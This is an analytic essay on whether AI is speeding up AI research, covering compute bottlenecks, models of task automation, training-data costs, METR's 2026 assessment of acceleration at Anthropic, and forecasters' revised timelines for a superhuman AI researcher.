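Before these estimates existed, sceptics borrowed σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI software progress to about six times today's pace however many AI researchers a lab had. Tom Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates for the wider economy imply ceilings of between 2 and about 100 times today's pace. Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could speed up progress in ways that have few equivalents in a washing-machine factory. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every piece of software the lab uses.

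The economic studies also typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, usually over a short period, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of σ move closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. The studies measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become cleverer and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.

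Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips doesn't, because a lab whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. However, Whitfill and Wu count experiments relative to the frontier run. If the useful experiments are near frontier scale, greater efficiency doesn't help, because it raises the effective compute of the experiments and the frontier run equally. Davidson replies that labs can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago.

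That history is open to dispute. In a forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader pointed out that a company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still put half its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the frontier run. The number of such experiments worldwide could then fall while each leading lab ran as many as before. Davidson replied that labs have probably expanded their frontier runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident. Extrapolating from small experiments may also miss methods that help only at large scale, a possibility Josephson treats as the crux of the debate.

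Another reader objected to the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes (a low σ), labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra compute would be almost useless, yet labs keep buying it. Davidson found this a compelling argument against a low σ for ordinary compute, but a less compelling one for frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

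The same reader imagined a lab with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. That lab would surely be much slower than OpenAI, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would be an odd coincidence if the benefits of better staff stopped at exactly the level of today's researchers, so a lab whose staff were better than OpenAI's by the same margin should be about ten times faster. A sceptic can reply that the slow lab would have more compute than it could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more, which suggests that compute already holds them back. Davidson concedes that this reply is possible but thinks the slow lab would still benefit from extra compute, for example by searching automatically through many designs.

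Davidson settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages. He says the two ends of that range give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000 times. The table above suggests that they diverge earlier. With 10,000 times the labour, research goes 15 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 100 times as fast if σ is 1. A company with 2,000 people would reach that much labour with 20 million AI researchers.

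The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute, which Davidson set at a half. With a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8, which is low enough for Davidson to find it implausible. If progress can go much more than eight times as fast, then either σ is higher than 0.83 or compute matters less than the labs' budgets suggest. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

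### Tasks that only people can do

Even with unlimited experiments, AI might be unable to do some of the research. Tadepalli models a lab whose research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, though most people would call it more capable. The lab has a fixed number of chips and human staff, and the tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1.

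Suppose the lab has 1,000 people, AI can do 90% of the tasks, and σ is 0.5. Even if AI labour were free and unlimited, the lab would still depend on its people for the remaining 10%. If *L* is the number of people and *h* is the share of tasks that only they can do, the most research the lab can produce is:

*L / h^(1/(1−σ)) = 1,000 / 0.1² = 100,000*

That is a hundred times what the people could do alone, and the lab can't exceed it by making AI more efficient. AI would have to learn some of the remaining tasks.

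Now suppose AI can do 99% of the tasks, but the lab's chips can supply only as much work as 1,000 people. People and AI together then do the work of at most 2,000 researchers. Automating the last 1% of tasks wouldn't change that limit, because the same amount of AI labour would be spread over more tasks.

A lab that wants its research to keep growing has to raise both limits, and in the long run its research grows only as fast as the slower of the two. Tadepalli proves this by writing both in terms of the level of software technology, *A*. The supply of AI labour grows as *A*^η, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks as *A*^(−μ), so the limit set by people grows as *A*^(μ/(1−σ)). As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if, and only if, both of these hold:

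*efficiency returns = λη/β > 1*

*capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1*

An explosion can happen even if AI never takes over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Most earlier work assumes a lab that has already automated every task. Chan and colleagues cite a model of combined software and hardware research in which an explosion is also possible while some tasks remain unautomated, but nobody has data on which tasks those would be.

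### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Efficiency returns are the *r* of 1.07 from the earlier section. Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody outside the labs has a list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 task categories and rated how far it has automated each one, but has published only the totals.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than *T* falls in proportion to *T*^(−*k*). With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. Horizons have grown by 1.93 log points a year, of which 45.8% comes from software, research staff have grown by 0.86, and σ is 0.61:

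*capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45*

This looks well above 1, but the values of *k* and σ are both uncertain. The value of *k* comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour gives a *k* of 0.52 and lowers capability returns to about 1.4. The σ of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, since no estimate exists for research tasks. Setting σ to zero instead lowers capability returns to about 1.3, and making both changes lowers them to about 0.5.

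Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times to see how such uncertainties combine. The middle 95% of draws ranged from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both returns were above the threshold of 1 in 49% of draws, only capability returns in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so in this model AI that is too expensive to run is a more likely obstacle than tasks that AI can't do. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would also remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw leads to an explosion, compared with 24% for the other five inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

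The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges don't reflect how likely each value is to be true. The share is close to half largely because the central estimate of efficiency returns is close to 1, so about half of the draws fall on each side of 1. Reading the same evidence differently would change the share. Using only the estimate based on prices gives efficiency returns of 1.36, and counting compute for experiments as a research input gives 0.80.

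The simulation also varies only the inputs, not the equations, and the equations leave out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments are a further complement, the supply of useful experiments from the same chips would also have to grow fast enough, and this third condition could only lower the 49%. Correcting another omission could raise it. The model would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient, as though enough adequate choices could equal one excellent choice.

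### Friction inside the lab

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks AI will speed up a lab by less than its skill at individual tasks would suggest. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, over 90% of the challenge is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert compares today's excitement with the hype around AutoML, which tried to automate model design. That hype peaked during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but AutoML never changed researchers' jobs.

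More agents may not help much either. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 5% of a project depends on one person's judgement, unlimited agents can make it at most 20 times as fast. Lambert observes that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents and that some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but that hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day to give them. Agents running on the same model also tend to produce the same solutions. People will still decide which projects get the chips, since companies are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to agents working alone.

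The limit on how many tasks a person can think of matters only while people set the tasks. Lambert expects AI managers to run into it soon too, but offers no evidence. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, so AI may yet acquire the judgement that Lambert sees as the last bottleneck.

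Lambert also expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but does not say on what scale. The ECI already rises roughly in a straight line, so the forecast could come true on that scale even if self-improvement did not weaken.

### What new training data costs

Data gets harder to buy as models improve. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Labs therefore pay experts to demonstrate difficult work or to build practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and gets a score. Fewer people know enough to teach a more capable model, and once a model is better than all of them, they may struggle to produce useful demonstrations.

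Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year. They spend tens of billions on compute, and by some guesses about 20% of that goes to generating data. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data. Nobody can yet say how many times more data, or how much more expensive data, another ten ECI points would take, though researchers can at least try to estimate the increase in compute.

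Models can make their own training data wherever a computer can check the results. A lab can have a model write many maths problems and solutions, keep the ones that pass the check, and train the next model on them. Much of AI research can be checked in a similar way, because an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the new model is better. In biology, checking a result often requires a slow and costly laboratory experiment.

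Davidson expects labs to get past the data limit quickly, mainly by finding ways for AI to learn from fewer examples. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that such learning is possible. "The market economy will find a way," Davidson told Transformer. AI systems can also pool their experience. If a field takes 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert may take part in ten of them, while an AI can learn from them all. In the forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argued that AI could gather more relevant experience in a year than an expert does in a lifetime. A reader objected that a sense of which experiments are worth running goes out of date as a field advances. AI would then need a steady supply of new experiments, which take compute and time.

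Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, thinks the need to collect data will slow even the automation of AI research. Much of the knowledge needed to run a lab's huge computing clusters or coordinate its dozens of projects exists only in its employees' heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing the job aloud. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and working out how to use them would take longer still. Many small delays like these could add several years to an intelligence explosion.

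Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for frontier labs. Its work on defending models against malicious instructions requires specialists in attacking models, and the supply of these specialists is limited. McIntyre says that expanding too quickly would "just produce slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field they are to master.

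The teenager's 20 hours show that learning from little data is possible, but they don't show how long researchers would take to get AI to do the same. Until then, the data shortage McIntyre describes would persist even if labs spent far more, because money can't quickly turn more people into leading experts. The shortage matters least in coding and in experiments on training methods, where models can check their own work. It therefore seems less likely to stop AI from improving its own algorithms than to delay the spread of those improvements to work that computers can't check.

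## Whether capability growth has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

On most measures, AI capability has grown faster since 2024. It should be growing more slowly by now if shortages of compute, people or data were already holding research back. It is harder to establish whether AI is the cause, because the 2024 speed-up came when AI gave researchers little help, and the evidence for a later speed-up comes mainly from a single company.

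### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues found that growth in their capability scores sped up in 2024. Frontier models gained 0.35 units a year (roughly 8 ECI points) before then and 0.69 units a year (roughly 16 points) afterwards. But their method for detecting changes of pace gave false alarms in 38% of tests on synthetic data, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. They started with only the early data, checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Curves that overfit the earlier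 data do badly on this test.

On three of the four measures, two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted scores best. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves predicted scores nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or has been accelerating throughout.

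WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions labs have not recently trained them for, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration is therefore well supported for that kind of work, but much less certain for work that is hard to check.

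Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, up from 6 before then. If 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, horizons now double about every four months instead of every ten.

Since September 2024, the ECI frontier has stayed close to a straight line. No model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 between early June and mid-August 2026, while the trend line rose to 164.5. By late October, the leading models had reached at least 166. The trend line was at 167.2 then, with a 90% interval from 163.7 to 173.1. The scores of released models therefore show no clear sign of a second change of pace.

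### More effort, or more from each unit of effort

A faster rise in scores could mean that labs put in more effort, or that they got more from the same effort. The table gives a rough estimate of how fast effective compute would have had to grow to produce each pace, based on the slope that Ho and colleagues estimated for training compute (a *k* of 0.168). The last column gives the growth that better methods would have had to supply, assuming that training compute grew fivefold a year throughout.

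| Period | ECI points a year | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share left for better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before the break | 8 | 8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, after the break | 16 | 61-fold | 12-fold |
| Epoch AI, ordinary models | 6 | 4.5-fold | 0.9-fold |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | 14 | 33-fold | 7-fold |

The 0.9 would mean methods got slightly worse before reasoning models, which isn't credible and shows how rough the calculation is. Still, both sets of figures imply that methods began improving several times as fast within a few months. Nothing suggests that researchers became that much more productive in 2024, so a change in how labs used their compute is a better explanation.

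Recent disclosures from the labs support it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. If a model's score rises while its pretraining loss stays the same, the gain must have come after pretraining.

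This happened repeatedly. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists the figures below, which use the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss but scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The extra points of late 2024 and early 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which labs had hardly used before and could expand cheaply.

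As Ord argued, these gains take little extra compute only until reinforcement learning uses much of a lab's total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the faster growth of time horizons, therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth in the ECI had not clearly slowed by October 2026. But labs don't publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so the period of low-compute gains may not have ended yet.

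Total effort has also grown faster. Ho and Whitfill used an estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year. Revenue is a more recent but weaker indicator of what labs can afford. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If research spending grew at similar rates, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean that labs were getting less from each tenfold increase in effort.

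Little of that money seems to have gone into larger final training runs at Anthropic. The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Other companies had already used more compute than that to train a model, so capability per unit of training compute has certainly risen, but capability per unit of total effort may not have risen, because the final run is a small part of that effort.

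### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The fullest account of the assessment's figures is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

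The internal data included scores for models that Anthropic never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date such a model by the day most employees got access to it. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. These scores matter because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, the internal models rule out the possibility that capability took a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The released models alone would leave that possibility open.

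METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) that the pace on METR's chart rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. The earlier period already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so this speed-up is in addition to the one in 2024.

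The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, including different assumptions about how hard the questions are, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

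Epoch's public scores allow a crude check. The following rates come from pairs of leading models at each company.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 | 22 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 17 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 17 |

Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.7, close to METR's estimate, while OpenAI's didn't change. Part of Anthropic's speedup may be catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 scored three points below GPT-5 and Fable 5 scored slightly above every OpenAI model. The comparison is also sensitive to the starting model. If OpenAI's later period starts with GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5 with almost the same score, OpenAI's pace becomes 21 points a year. The comparison also leaves out any models OpenAI hasn't released.

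More training compute doesn't seem to explain the change at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident of this, though Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. McCandlish's figure also supports this. If points still took as much effective compute as they did for Llama models, gaining 15 points a year would require effective compute to grow about 40-fold a year, and gaining 29 points would require about 1,400-fold growth. Nobody thinks Anthropic's methods improved that much. The old conversion between compute and points evidently no longer works for models that learn so much after pretraining, and nobody outside the labs has a new one.

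Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose which of its conclusions depended on redacted material. It says much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but must rely on METR's account for most of the rest.

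### What the labs say about their own speed

Anthropic has been slightly more cautious in public than in private. Its public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

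The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met if capability is advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the reason. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed the policy's early-warning threshold.

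Pachocki's loss curve for OpenAI's models shows how pretraining improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November, but not how much of the work AI did. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding agents has risen a hundredfold. That figure reflects how heavily staff use the agents and doesn't measure how much they gain from them.

Figures for individual productivity are larger but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put this figure into several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which would be false if agents write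 longer code, or code for minor experiments that nobody would previously have bothered to run.

In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty people have giving calibrated answers about how much AI helps them. Anthropic employees now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

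METR has since used a more direct method, a randomized experiment described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method avoids the main weakness of self-reports because nobody has to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken. But this was a pilot with one task, and that task had the kind of clear numerical goal that suits AI agents best.

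### Why doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the staff's speed

A 12-fold speed-up for employees and a twofold speed-up in capability can both be true. Effective compute grows when training compute increases or software improves. If each supplies half the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software supplies two-thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

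Software progress in turn depends on researchers and on compute for experiments. Cotra reasons that, in a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. In that model, making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labs used to offset this by hiring at a steady rate, but that rate only supports the old pace. The help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that, several months into the acceleration, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as fast, which is close to what the researchers report. The estimate is very uncertain and assumes that AI caused the doubling, so its agreement with their reports doesn't independently confirm that assumption.

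Other estimates of AI's effect are somewhat higher. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that AI progress would speed up by a factor of 1.75 if all of a lab's staff worked four times as fast. It considered such a speed-up very unlikely at the time.

### How much of the speed-up to credit to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It says this judgement is substantially uncertain and that other factors probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025. Its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

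The argument that acceleration came before AI was much help therefore applies to the 2024 break and perhaps to late 2025, but not to the pace of October 2026. At the time of the 2024 break, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic also credited the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people responsible. So capability growth can speed up considerably without AI doing the research. This also makes the 80% figure harder to accept without evidence, because a lab that had sped up before for other reasons could have done so again.

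Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability appeared earlier, makes the sharper objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab whose researchers have more ideas will want more compute to test them. Take Greenblatt's version of the relation:

*software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If AI multiplies labour by 4 and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the lab also multiplies its research compute by 4, progress becomes 4 times as fast, and AI labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for research compute.

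METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. However, Tadepalli's assumption that the lab increased both inputs by the same factor is a strong one. Research compute may become harder to obtain as a lab uses more of it, because the chips have to come from training or from paying customers. A lab that can't get enough would depend more on AI labour for its gains, so AI's share would be higher.

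Whether the extra compute should count as AI's contribution depends on the question. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase is a consequence of better AI, and METR's larger share fairly describes what caused the speed-up. But a software intelligence explosion has to continue with the same chips, so only the part due to AI labour counts when predicting one. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.7 times as fast if credited with 80% of the increase, or 1.4 times as fast if credited with 44%.

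### Forecasts that moved on one laboratory's figures

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, changed its predictions within days of METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had said that the group's forecasts had barely moved. The group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they took METR's figures to mean AI was speeding up progress by at least that much.

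All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI systems with the world's best human researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

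The group's several methods give dates more than a year apart. Its full model starts from a wide range of assumptions and keeps only those that reproduce a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gives a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May makes the predicted dates later, because most of the remaining assumptions imply faster growth than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. A simpler extrapolation of how good AI is at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027 and doesn't require any further acceleration. Extending the trend in employees' own reports gives mid-2028.

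METR's report was the biggest influence on the change, so the forecasts share its weaknesses. It relies on one company, mostly well-specified tasks, and an 80% figure that METR calls a guess. Selecting model runs that match a figure of 1.7 also treats that figure as a measurement. If Tadepalli's split is right and the figure is 1.4, the same filter would keep slower runs. Still, the group had reason to revise its views even before settling the exact number. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and most of METR's range lies above that.

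The simpler extrapolation is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that the recent pace continues. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain as much in 2027 as they did in the two years before October 2025, regardless of what caused the speed-up or whether AI can sustain it.

### A doubled pace does not require a self-sustaining loop

Sustained acceleration requires a feedback loop with a strength above 1, as the section on self-improvement explained. A weaker loop still amplifies the growth that comes from hiring people and buying chips. Suppose its strength is 0.5, and outside growth would bring ten points a year by itself. Those ten points improve the AI researchers enough to bring another five, the five bring 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. In general, once the pace has settled:

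*pace with AI = pace without AI / (1 − strength)*

A pace that settles at twice its old level therefore implies a strength of only 0.5. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implies 0.41, and a 1.4-fold speed-up implies 0.29. These are close to the strengths of 0.34 and 0.56 obtained earlier from data up to April 2026. If the pace is still rising, the true strength is higher. At a strength of 1 or above, the pace would never settle.

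A doubled pace could come from a single improvement in tools whose benefit will soon run out, from a weak feedback loop that has settled at a steady pace, or from a strong loop at an early stage, and current scores aren't enough to tell which. If outside inputs grow no faster than before, Anthropic's pace would fall back towards 15 points a year in the first case, stay near 30 in the second and keep rising in the third.

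A speedup would be hard to detect in its first six months. A lab that speeds up from 29 to 40 points a year would be only five or six points ahead of the steady trend by then, which is within Epoch's interval for the next record model in early December 2026 (about four points below the trend to six above it). A full year of faster growth would be clear enough, but that is a long time to wait if the loop really is self-sustaining.

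How much each extra point of capability helps researchers could be an earlier sign. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining loop needs each ECI point to raise research output by at least 15%. In METR's pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The two models are 7.5 points apart, so the gain was about 8% per point. Cotra's tenfold speed-up also comes to about 8% per point if it built up from almost nothing over a year in which the AECI rose 29 points.

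Both figures are about half the threshold, but the gap can nearly close if we assume that one researcher working twice as fast is worth more than two researchers, who may duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, making researchers ten times as fast has the same effect as having 46 times as many, which raises the 8% to 14%. Adjusting for labour being only part of research then brings it back to between 7% and 8%.

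The trend in this number is more informative than its level. Lifland and colleagues argue that each point must recently have been adding more help than the one before, and they extrapolate that rise in one of the methods that lead them to 2027. METR could test this by repeating its randomised trial with each new model, on a wider range of tasks. If the gain stays at 8% per point, the acceleration should level off. If it rises past the threshold, the loop could sustain itself even while benchmark scores look ordinary.

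The most decisive evidence would come from a lab whose research compute and staff had stopped growing. If its models kept improving at an increasing rate, neither chips nor hiring could be the reason. No leading lab is in that position, because all of them are expanding as fast as they can, but policy could put one there. Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits on capability and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Tadepalli thinks the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. Such a restriction would also help identify the cause of progress, which would slow markedly if compute had been driving it and much less if AI labour had. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to track how much AI speeds up its research, alongside other measures, and to share data with OpenAI and other labs.
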